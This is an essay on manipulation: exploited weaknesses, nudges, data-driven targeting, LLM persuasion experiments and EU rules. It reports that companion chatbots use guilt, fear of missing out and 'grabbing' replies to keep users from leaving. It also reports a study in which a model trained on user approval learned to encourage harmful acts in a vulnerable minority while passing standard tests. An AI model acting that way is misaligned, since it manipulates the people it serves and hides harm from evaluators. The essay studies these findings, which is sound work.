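Susser and colleagues distinguish weaknesses that all people share from those that come with a person's social position and those that come from a person's own history or character. Nearly everyone is swayed by the first number they hear, follows the crowd to some extent, and reacts to how a fact is framed. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% of patients survive it than when they hear that 10% die. People also care about reaching goals, even arbitrary ones. Uber reportedly used this by telling drivers who were about to log off that they were $10 short of earning $330.

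Other weaknesses are more common in certain groups. Children have little experience of sales talk, seriously ill people may accept any promise of a cure, and people in poverty may have to take credit on terms that others would refuse. EU consumer law and the EU AI Act both give such groups special protection. But group membership is only a rough guide to who is vulnerable, since a pensioner, for example, may know a lot about investment fraud.

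A weakness can also be specific to one person. Barnhill cites the journalist Jane Mayer, who reported that Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, thought people could easily manipulate President George W. Bush by appealing to his wish to look like a man who makes hard choices.

Some weaknesses are temporary. A widow may agree to things in the week of the funeral that she would refuse a month later. Someone who still feels guilty about last week's quarrel may give way if his partner mentions it during a new one. Susser and colleagues imagine banks advertising high-interest loans to people just when they are desperate for money. The philosopher Michael Cholbi writes that people whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that go against their own values.

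These groups overlap, and no list of them can be complete, because almost any trait can become a weakness in the wrong setting. Barnhill calls this a contextual weakness. In one of her examples, a member of Congress gives a speech full of obscure programmes and acronyms, then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and says the bill will wreck the economy. Looking for a simple way to make sense of a mass of detail usually serves people well, but the speaker has made it a weakness for listeners who seize on the chart.

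### Knowing about a weakness and profiting from it

A homeowner bakes cookies before showing her house to buyers because she knows the smell will make them more eager to make an offer. Barnhill counts this as manipulation. If the owner had baked them because she was hungry, the smell might have had the same effect, but she would have benefited from the buyers' weakness without exploiting it. Susser and colleagues agree that exploiting a vulnerability requires knowing something about what it is and how to use it.

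Kling's *Phools and Their Money* reports that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, in their book *Phishing for Phools*, define phishing as getting people to do things that serve the "phisherman" but not the target. This definition doesn't require any knowledge on the phisherman's part. Akerlof and Shiller argue that markets naturally lead entrepreneurs to discover ways of exploiting other people's weaknesses. A shop could do this without understanding any psychology, by keeping whichever layout sells the most.

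A test of manipulation would be too strict if it required the influencer to fully understand the weakness. A salesman who notices that tired customers stop reading contracts, and so keeps them talking until evening, knows enough. But profiting from a weakness shouldn't be enough by itself, or the hungry homeowner would be a manipulator. The hard cases are those where someone knows that a method works but not why. The designers of the notification app, for instance, knew that visits were rising but not which messages were responsible. Once users complain and the designers read the messages, the designers can no longer plead ignorance if they let the app keep sending them.

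A person can know someone's weakness without exploiting it. *Manipulation Privacy and Choice* points out that market actors in contracts, joint ventures and professional relationships regularly tell each other about their weaknesses. A dentist who learns that a patient is terrified of needles can use that knowledge to calm him or to sell him an expensive sedative he doesn't need.

### Emotional blackmail, charity appeals and courtship

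Rudinow's criterion fits open emotional blackmail better than a test of concealment does. If Irving tells Tonya that he will end their friendship unless she changes her plan, he hides nothing, but he exploits her fear of losing him. The mother who talks about sitting alone at the holiday table does much the same to her son.

The son's weakness is less obvious. Barnhill says guilt trips target a tendency to excessive guilt, a neurotic character, low self-esteem, "or just tender-heartedness". Most people would call tender-heartedness a virtue, and it becomes a weakness here only because his mother uses it to get her way. But if affection and kindness can count as weaknesses, the criterion could cover nearly every appeal to feeling. For example, a charity that describes hungry children relies on pity, and a man who charmingly asks for a date relies on attraction.

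Competition provides more examples. Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* discusses cases from the philosopher Gibert, such as playing on someone's ego in a negotiation or getting into an opponent's head during a game. Gibert's intuition is that these involve no wrong at all, not even one that other considerations would have to outweigh. That may be right, but it doesn't settle whether they are manipulation. A tennis player who unnerves her opponent plainly exploits a weakness, and both players may accept that as part of the game. Charity and courtship are a bigger problem for the criterion, because most people would deny that an honest appeal or an ordinary flirtation manipulates anybody.

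A defender can reply that appealing to a feeling exploits a weakness only if the feeling is out of place in the decision. In two of Barnhill's cases, a father uses guilt to influence his daughter Janice. In one, he thinks her holiday in Brazil is too expensive, but he gets her to cancel it by repeating that her parents will be sick with fear. In the other, Janice has embezzled money, and he makes her feel guilty until she returns it. Only the embezzlement warrants guilt. Robert Noggle makes the same point about famine. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that the listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves, is offering what Noggle calls "non-rational counselling". A charity that told a student he would personally be to blame for a child's death if he kept his last ten pounds would not be offering such counselling.

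The reply also works for courtship. Attraction is a good reason to go on a date, so a flirtatious invitation needn't exploit anything. Barnhill contrasts this with a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient to make him take his heart medicine. His liking for her has no bearing on whether he needs it. *Unsavory Seduction and Manipulation* begins with a more troubling case from *The Game*, Neil Strauss's book about pickup artists. One of them asks an uninterested waitress questions that bring back earlier feelings of attraction, then ties those feelings to his own gestures and touches, so her response has very little to do with him.

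A drawback of this reply is that the weakness alone no longer identifies manipulation. Anyone applying the test must also decide which feelings suit which decisions. But the reply does explain why the same appeal can be innocent in one setting and manipulative in another.

### Correcting a bias and exploiting it

Susser and colleagues call a nudge manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. They think most of the nudges that advocates of nudging recommend are done openly and correct a vulnerability instead of exploiting it. A nutrition label, for example, helps shoppers slow down and make a more informed choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that someone chose the information on the label, and that a calorie count may lead people to think about health when they would otherwise have thought about taste. A shopper can still read the calorie count and choose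 by taste.

They regard the cafeteria with fruit at eye level as "plausibly manipulative", because it relies on a bias and is meant to work outside people's awareness. But the arrangement can also correct a weakness, since many customers want to eat better and find cake hard to resist. The manager would then be using one weakness, the habit of taking what comes first, to counteract another.

The weakness that a method uses seems to matter more for identifying manipulation than the weakness it counteracts. A manager who moved cakes to eye level to raise profits would be using the same habit, in the same way, as one who put salad there, and it would be odd if the choice of food determined whether she was manipulating anyone. Like the salad eaters, the nurse's patient is better off, but she got him to take his medicine by using something irrelevant. The good result is relevant to whether she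 was justified.

One nudge that Susser and colleagues discuss is harder to classify. Minnesota told its residents that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping that the rest would pay too. Susser and colleagues think this may have been manipulative because the state may have hidden its purpose. The message certainly uses people's tendency to conform, and it could exploit some residents that way. But it would have corrected a mistake for any resident who had been cheating because he assumed that everyone did.

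### Calling people vulnerable

Writers sometimes disagree at a basic level about what counts as a weakness. Barnhill says that a bakery doesn't manipulate passers-by when it puts fresh cookies in an open window, since a delicious smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie. But according to Boudreaux (2016), in *A Phishy Thesis*, Akerlof and Shiller treat the aroma from Cinnabon's shops as a way of tempting people to buy what they don't really want. Boudreaux, an economist, mocks the idea of "helpless phools" who buy too many oranges because of the brand name Sunkist.

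His mockery raises a serious worry, because calling people vulnerable implies that they can't be relied on to look after themselves, and the person saying it usually exempts himself. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, sceptics will find its picture of human beings inaccurate and "impossibly condescending". Akerlof and Shiller respond that people make a lot of bad decisions, with outcomes no one could possibly want.

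Their response is convincing for outcomes such as losing one's savings to a fraud. It is much less convincing for cinnamon rolls, because many people do want them, and an economist who calls this a weakness may only be expressing his own taste. Mistaking a preference for a weakness is most dangerous when the label covers a whole group. A bank that refused credit to poor people because they were "vulnerable" would deny them a choice that some of them had good reason to make.

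But a test based on weakness can avoid some of the condescension. A rule against exploiting weaknesses restricts sellers without stopping anyone from buying. Rudinow's definition also depends on what weakness the influencer supposed the target to have, so an investigator can often rely on the influencer's own opinion. If a company identifies the moments when teenagers feel worthless and sells advertising for those moments, it has already judged those teenagers to be vulnerable.

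### Companion apps and the user's goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, and most of them earn more the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. Across three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and on some platforms the share rose above half in long conversations. A user who says goodbye has made clear that she wants to leave, so nobody else has to decide for her that she would be better off leaving.

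The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and send a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app. Two researchers read the replies, developed six categories of manipulation from them, and coded each reply independently. They agreed almost perfectly and analysed only the replies on which they agreed.

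On average, 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps used at least one tactic. The figure was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The average excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which used no tactics. In Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), De Freitas said the number was much larger than the team had anticipated.

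These figures depend on what the coders counted. Their most common category, premature exit, includes replies like "You're leaving already?", which a human host might say out of politeness. Several of the apps let people chat with many different characters, some written by other users. A real user might have chosen a character to play a possessive role, whereas the researchers picked popular characters at random.

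To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. Participants then said goodbye, and Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table gives the results alongside each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the audit. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

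| Reply to the farewell | Share in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect: leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond: the user owes an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out: there is one more thing to tell | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
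| Restraint: the chatbot "grabs" the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the farewell | 3% | not tested | not tested |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. Fear of missing out had by far the largest effect, though it added less than a minute and a half. Because the participants said goodbye on the experimenters' instructions, the experiment can't show how well the tactics work on people who want to leave.

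Questionnaires gave some idea of which weaknesses were involved. The promise of one more thing made people curious. The other tactics made people angry, and some wrote back to complain. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the effects, and neither did guilt, even when Jessie wrote that it existed solely for the user. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that one short chat doesn't create enough closeness for people to feel guilty. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might react differently, but the experiment didn't test this.

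Manners seem to have mattered too. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 43% of them answered politely, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One person whom the chatbot had just "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after eight in the evening. Such courtesy is a good example of Barnhill's contextual weakness, because a habit that serves people well with each other wastes their time when they apply it to software that has no feelings to hurt.

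The team replicated its result on fear of missing out with 1,160 people chosen to represent the US population. Appealing to this fear worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, and again raised curiosity but not enjoyment. The replication makes a chance result unlikely, though one by an outside group would be more convincing.

In a last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional companion and rated it. They saw all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. The guilt appeal and the restraint made them much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The appeal to fear of missing out did neither, although it had been the most effective tactic. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas says that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. However, the ratings suggest that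 people do notice it to some extent but don't mind it much.

On Rudinow's test, the guilt appeal is easier to classify than the appeal to curiosity. It plays on the user's kindness, so it would count as attempted manipulation even though nobody in the experiment stayed out of guilt. It is less clear that curiosity is a weakness. A friend who says "before you go, one more thing" and then passes on some news isn't exploiting anything. The tactic becomes exploitative if the chatbot has nothing to tell and creates the curiosity only to delay the user.

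To apply Rudinow's test, we also need to know who supposed that users had these weaknesses, and the study doesn't show this. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers wrote instructions for such replies, whether training produced them, or whether the companies knew how common they were. The result for Flourish does suggest that a company can avoid such replies.

Most recent American bills on chatbots require regular reminders that the user is talking to software, according to Karpas. Such labels have mostly failed to make people harder to persuade. Legislators worried about exploited weaknesses could instead restrict what a companion chatbot may say after a user says goodbye, and inspectors could check compliance by sending farewells, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The rule would need an exception for goodbyes that sound like suicide notes.

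## Targeting: what tailoring to the person adds

The companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues tested tried to delay users who were leaving, but had almost no information about them. An app with a year of stored conversations could use guilt only on lonely users and promise one more secret only to curious ones. Many people would find this worse than using the same tactic on everyone. Whether it is more manipulative or only more effective depends on what targeting adds.

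### Five steps from data to message

Targeting can involve up to five steps, starting with collecting data. People hand over some of it on purpose and leave the rest behind when they browse, pay by card or drive past a number-plate reader. The legal scholar Ryan Calo, whose work Susser and colleagues discuss, describes disclosure ratcheting, in which a company nudges people into revealing more than they meant to, then uses what they reveal to design better nudges.

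The second step is to infer a trait or a mood. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* repeats a well-known finding that an algorithm given 300 of a person's Facebook "likes" can judge her personality more accurately than her spouse can. Such predictions are still imprecise. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which digital traces correlated with personality scores at between 0.29 and 0.40, depending on the trait. Even a correlation of 0.40 leaves 84% of the variation in scores unexplained. Software that predicts this well may be useful to an advertiser with a million customers, but it will misjudge many of them.

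The third step is choosing the moment. People see a poster only when they walk past it, but an app can send a notification at whatever hour its user is most likely to give in. The fourth step is adapting the message, which used to be expensive because somebody had to write every version. A language model can now write them from a one-line instruction.

The last step is learning from the response. In A/B testing, a company shows different versions to different users and keeps the one that works best. What it learns from one user also improves its guesses about similar users, so it may find weaknesses that those users haven't noticed in themselves. A system that learns this way can skip the second step. The notification app, for example, can discover that a certain user comes back after late-evening messages without classifying her as lonely.

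These steps are separable, so evidence about one is only weak evidence about the others. A company may be good at guessing people's moods, for example, but have no idea what to say to them.

### Facebook's teenagers and Cambridge Analytica

The 2017 report on Facebook in *The Australian* was mainly about the first two steps. It said Facebook could monitor teenagers' posts, pictures and online activity in real time to work out when they felt "anxious", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook replied that the work was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. Susser and colleagues point out that the company denied targeting teenagers by mood but did not deny that it could.

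The main dispute is over the third step, whether anyone used these inferences to time advertisements. Senator Grassley's letter gives reason to doubt the company's denial but doesn't prove that the targeting happened. The leaked claim also doesn't show how accurate the inferences were, or whether a girl who felt useless was more likely to buy a beauty product. Susser and colleagues nevertheless call the practice in the document "manipulative beyond any doubt" and treat the company's involvement as the only open question. They are entitled to do so if manipulation is judged by conduct rather than effect.

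The data collection is the best-established part of the Cambridge Analytica affair. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at Cambridge, offered American voters a few dollars to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app, and a few hundred thousand took it. At the time, Facebook also let app developers collect data about users' friends, and it later estimated that up to 87 million people were affected. In December 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission found that Cambridge Analytica had deceived the quiz-takers about what it was collecting.

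Much of what people believe about the later steps comes from the company. Alexander Nix, its chief executive, said in a 2016 speech that it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States. Christopher Wylie, who helped found the company and later became a whistleblower, said it used what it knew about people to "target their inner demons". Nix was selling a service and Wylie was exposing a scandal, so both had reason to make the methods sound powerful. Britain's Information Commissioner, who investigated the company, told Parliament in October 2020 that its models were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build them.

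Susser and colleagues write that Cambridge Analytica's efforts probably didn't decide the 2016 election, but that it "seems incontrovertible" that they worked at some level. The second claim goes further than their evidence. They cite an experiment in which other researchers matched advertisements to personality, and that experiment has its own problems. Even a flawless experiment would show only that such matching can work, not that Cambridge Analytica did it well.

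### Necessary, sufficient or aggravating

A hotel-booking site could tell every visitor that only one room is left when there are fifty. It would need no information about individual visitors, since most people dislike missing out. Most people would call this manipulation, even though it isn't tailored to anyone. The message is aimed at people who want a hotel room, but if that counted as targeting, every message with an intended audience would be targeted.

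Targeting isn't sufficient for manipulation either. A good doctor learns that her patient is an engineer, notices that he is frightened, waits until the sedative has worn off and explains the operation in engineering terms. She watches his face and tries again if he looks lost. She has gone through all five steps, but this is still rational persuasion, because she adapts the explanation to help him examine her reasons and perhaps reject them. Another doctor who learned the same facts might tailor his approach just as closely by bringing the consent form late at night, when the patient is too tired to argue.

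Both cases fit Susser and colleagues' view that targeting only makes manipulation worse. But one of their examples suggests that targeting can also help make a message manipulative. They judge that Uber's messages telling drivers they were close to an earnings goal were not manipulative, because the messages were neither hidden nor much targeted. They then imagine a version in which the company ties the goal to a driver's unpaid bills and sends the message when he is desperate. They say manipulation would be a worry if he didn't know how the system worked.

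Targeting can make an innocent message manipulative by adding concealment or an exploited weakness, neither of which the good doctor's tailoring adds. The words on the driver's screen could be the same in both versions, but in the second the company hides why he is seeing this figure now and uses a weakness it learned about from his data. Similarly, the beauty advertisement would be ordinary on a bus shelter, but it exploits a weakness when it appears on the phone of a girl who has just written that she hates her face.

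Another reason Susser and colleagues worry about close targeting is that they expect it to work better. Experiments support this expectation only weakly.

### Experiments on personalised messages

*Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz and colleagues, 2017) is still the best-known evidence that targeting works. In three field experiments, the researchers showed advertisements to more than 3.5 million people. They matched the wording to people's extraversion or openness to experience, which they estimated from Facebook likes instead of a personality test. Matched advertisements drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

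Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) argued in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that these designs could not support a causal conclusion, because the groups might have differed in something other than the match that affected what they bought. *The A-B Test Deception* explains how this can happen even when an advertiser uses a platform's own tools for randomised tests. The platform's algorithm delivers each advertisement to the users it predicts will respond, so two advertisements reach different mixes of people. One may then draw more clicks because its audience is more responsive. Matching may still have an effect, but we can't infer its size from the 40% and 50% figures.

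Later researchers had language models write the messages. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran four studies with 1,788 people. In the first, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for an iPhone advertisement aimed at "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another aimed at someone "reserved and quiet". Participants saw both together and rated which was more effective. More extraverted people tended to favour the extravert's advertisement, and the same pattern held for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. In a larger repetition with 471 people, each additional standard deviation of extraversion went with a preference for the extravert's version that was 0.29 standard deviations stronger. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the advertisements to personality made no significant difference.

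Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found something similar with real political advertisements in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024). They chose ten that had run on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. In two rounds, with 440 and 804 participants, people rated an advertisement as more persuasive when it matched their level of openness. But both this experiment and the iPhone one measured how persuasive people found a message, which doesn't show that it changed their minds.

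In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) assigned 900 people to argue a set position on a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4, and measured their opinions before and after the debate. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without them (95% confidence interval 26.0 to 160.7). When GPT-4 lacked them, the odds were 21.9% higher, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents who had the facts were no more persuasive than those who didn't.

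These results made news as evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive. Testing that claim requires comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. The original article reported a significant difference between the two (p = 0.04), but Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error in September 2026 (*Author Correction*, 2026). In the corrected analysis, the odds were 48.7% higher with the data, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6% and the p-value is 0.07. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but not how much of that advantage came from the data.

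Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of personalisation more precisely in a much larger experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. In it, 76,977 British adults took part in three studies of chatbots arguing about political issues. The researchers personalised the chatbots in three ways. The simplest was to give the chatbot the participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it. The second was to train models on conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about the participant, such as age and party. In the third, a separate model used all of this information to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

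On average, personalising moved people 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalising in any of the studies added more than one point. By comparison, a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.34 points, and one told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.60. Personal data seems to have mattered much less than giving everyone a lot of information. Some of that information was false, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

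Results from 2026 haven't settled whether tailoring makes an appeal more effective. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of them. Appeals personalised to the wrong profile did worst in both.

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot is more persuasive when it adapts to a person's state during the conversation. Each of the 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset and held four conversations with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against an opinion they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received measurements of the participant's heart rate and pupil size, and was told to infer the participant's state and adjust its tone without mentioning this. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the adapting chatbot 1.42 points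 more persuasive on a seven-point scale. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

These differences are large, but the experiment was small and the two chatbots differed in more than the data they received. The one without sensing also lacked the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a tone. The adapting chatbot asked fewer questions and made more plain statements, which might have persuaded people even without the heart-rate data. A third chatbot with the same instructions but someone else's heart rate would have helped to separate these explanations. The gap in ratings shrank to 0.33 points after the experimenters revealed the sensing. People may discount a chatbot that reads their bodies, or they may just have been tired, because the revelation always came halfway through.

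### Why the results differ

Akbulut and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to differences in how researchers define and carry out personalisation. The choice of comparison seems especially important. The iPhone studies compared an advertisement for extraverts with one for introverts. An extravert who prefers the first may like it no more than a good advertisement written for everyone, and may simply be put off by the second. The donation study compared personalised messages with both generic and wrongly personalised ones, and only the advantage over the wrongly personalised ones appeared consistently. According to *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, a strong generic message often does nearly as well as a personalised one.

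Researchers also disagree about which data are worth having. An earlier experiment by Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found no benefit when a language model tailored political messages to people's demographics. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who worked on the iPhone studies, objected that the messages were barely tailored and that demographic facts are a poor substitute for psychological ones. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that the model had tailored its messages only slightly and that better methods might work better. But they pointed out that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can actually obtain these facts. Their point matters more for judging present-day campaigns than for judging a companion app, whose users regularly tell it about their fears.

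Even a chatbot that receives no personal data adapts to its user by reading what she writes and answering her objections. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points measure what extra data and training add to that adaptation. Conversations with GPT-4o persuaded people 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model did. Some of that advantage may come from responding to the particular person, although a conversation also leaves room for more arguments.

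All of these experiments mainly test the fourth step, adapting the message. The researchers recruited people and tried to persuade every one of them. An advertiser who targets can also choose whom to leave alone, and we can learn little about what the advertiser gains from that choice by looking at an average over all participants.

### A message that moves two people in a hundred

Suppose a message moves 2% of people by 30 percentage points and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points, which is a little more than personalisation added in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies. Most readers of a scientific paper would consider that average negligible, even though two in every hundred people moved by 30 points.

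Anyone who judges this message by how an ordinary person responds will find it harmless, because an ordinary person is one of the 98. This problem arises in EU consumer law, which judges many practices by their effect on an average consumer. An experiment could easily miss the effect too. If people's answers vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, an experimenter comparing two groups would need about 17,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points. If she knew in advance who was susceptible and recruited only them, fewer than ten per group would be enough.

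A sender who knows who is susceptible can write only to them. Suppose 2% of a million people are susceptible. If he writes to everyone, he moves 20,000 people, and the message has no effect on the other 980,000. Some of those people will see through it, and a few may complain or call a journalist. If he writes only to the susceptible 2%, the average effect on recipients rises from 0.6 points to 30, even though he moves the same 20,000 people. He also sends a fiftieth as many messages, and nobody outside the susceptible group sees them.

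Real targeting would be much less exact. Suppose the sender's software selects 100,000 people out of the million and catches half of the susceptible people. One recipient in ten is then susceptible, and the average effect on recipients is 3 points. He misses 10,000 people he could have influenced, and 90,000 unaffected people still see the message, but the average effect per message is five times what it would be if he wrote to everyone. Poor inferences about individuals can still be worth paying for, which may explain why companies buy them.

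The small averages in the experiments don't show whether anything like this is happening. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that personalisation moved everyone slightly further, or that it moved about 1.4% of people 30 points further and had no effect on the rest. To tell which happened, researchers would have to identify people likely to be susceptible beforehand and report their results separately.

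Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how an AI model can learn to target a small minority without being told to. They trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 on approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs or violence. Most approved of sensible advice, but a few, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, approved when it encouraged them to give in.

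When only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while advising everyone else properly. This earned the most approval because the two kinds of user rewarded different treatment. The researchers then ran standard tests for flattery and toxic language. The trained model scored no differently from the original because the tests contained none of the cues that set off the bad advice.

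The users in this experiment were language models, and the researchers had planted the cues. The result therefore doesn't show how many real people would reward such advice, or how easily a chatbot could recognise them. It does show that an evaluator can test a model on thousands of ordinary conversations and miss what it does to vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues recommend looking closely at conversations like those used to train the model. Outside evaluators usually can't do this, because only the developer has the training conversations.

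### EU rules that restrict targeting itself

Some EU rules avoid these measurement problems by restricting targeting regardless of its effect. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Article 26 bans platforms from showing people advertisements based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as their health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person from their data. If a platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, Article 28 bans it from showing them advertisements based on profiling that uses any of their personal data. Small companies are exempt from both articles.

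Article 28 would cover the fourteen-year-old's beauty advertisement whether or not she understood why she was seeing it or bought anything. It would also cover an advertisement for a geometry set chosen because she had been looking up triangles. Legislators accepted this breadth to get a rule that regulators can enforce without running experiments. But a company may still place the beauty advertisement beside a make-up video, where it will reach many insecure girls without using data about any of them. Platforms also don't have to collect extra data to find out users' ages, so a girl who says she is nineteen may lose the protection.

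Adults have less protection under these articles. Feeling ugly isn't on the list of sensitive data, although a platform that inferred depression would be using data about health. Article 26 also requires platforms to tell users the main criteria used to select them for an advertisement. This makes the targeting less hidden but may not make it less effective. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports a pilot study of 565 people in which a pop-up warning before each targeted advertisement did not significantly reduce its persuasiveness.

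Political advertising has stricter rules. Under the EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025, anyone who uses personal data to target a political advertisement online must have collected the data from the person herself and have her explicit consent to use it for political advertising. Profiling with sensitive data is forbidden even if she consents, and no one may target people known to be more than a year below voting age. These rules would have barred an operation like Cambridge Analytica's from the start, because the quiz-takers' friends had never provided their data or agreed to its use. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by ending all political advertising in the EU in autumn 2025, whether targeted or not.

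The two articles of the Digital Services Act cover only advertisements, which the Act defines as messages that someone pays a platform to promote. The notification app's late-evening messages promote the app itself, so neither article covers them, however closely the software tailors them to each user. The articles also don't cover a companion chatbot that has learned what makes a particular person stay.

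## Bad reasons, induced mistakes and indifference to the truth

Two doctors can tailor a conversation equally closely to the same patient, one to help him think about an operation and the other to catch him when he is too tired to think. The doctors differ in what they are trying to do to the patient's reasoning, and several philosophers base their test for manipulation on that difference. Their tests also address how to tell whether a feeling suits a decision, a question that the test of exploited weakness left open.

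### Leading someone astray

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, traces much of the recent debate to a 1996 article by Robert Noggle. Noggle pictures the mind as having levers for belief, desire and emotion, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant to the decision, desires should fit what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Noggle later describes this as trying to give the target a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, misplaced attention or disproportionate guilt.

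On this view, whether influence is manipulative depends on its direction, not its method. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own beliefs is doing therapy, even though conditioning is not rational persuasion. Noggle models his definition on lying. Just as a liar tries to make someone believe something false, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of an ideal. His definition is a conduct test because it describes an attempt.

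Noggle applies the test to the cafeteria and concludes that putting salad at eye level is a kind of trickery, because it draws attention to a fact that has no bearing on what to eat. Cohen (2025) disagrees in *An Elusive Concept*, arguing that nobody can attend to everything and that a customer with a short lunch break who takes the first decent dish he sees is not thinking badly. This is a good objection, and it shows how much the test depends on where one sets the ideal.

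Claudia Mills proposed a narrower test in 1995, under which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. One of Cohen's examples fits this well. People waiting at a photocopier are more likely to let someone go first if he gives a reason, and research found that "because I have to make some copies" worked as well as saying he was in a rush. He says nothing false, but he gives no real reason for going first. Barnhill objects that Mills's test leaves out the homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing, since she doesn't offer the smell to buyers as a reason for anything.

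### Why self-interest might matter

Barnhill accepts the core of Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In one of her invented cases, the political adviser Karl Rove tells President George W. Bush that decisions that look tough will get him re-elected, and Bush invades Iraq for that reason. Rove knows that going to war to win an election falls far short of any ideal, but he seems only to have given advice. The father who makes Janice feel guilty about her holiday, however, does manipulate her. Barnhill argues that the cases differ because excessive guilt typically works against the person who feels it, while excessive self-interest typically works in the person's favour.

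She therefore adds the condition that the influence must make the target fall short of ideals in ways that are typically not in the target's self-interest, or are likely not to be in the present context. The word "typically" lets her still count the flirtatious nurse as a manipulator. The nurse's patient benefits from taking his medicine, but letting flirtation settle medical questions is typically not in a patient's interest. The clause about context covers a swindler who stokes an investor's greed. That greed may have served the investor well before, but it will now cost him his savings.

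This condition lets Barnhill define a weakness as any trait or tendency that inclines a person to miss these ideals, usually to that person's disadvantage. A test based on exploited weakness and a test based on ideals then give nearly the same results. She also has to exclude lying and plain intimidation, which she doesn't regard as manipulation, and she concedes that readers may find these exclusions ad hoc.

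### Using a person's reasoning against her

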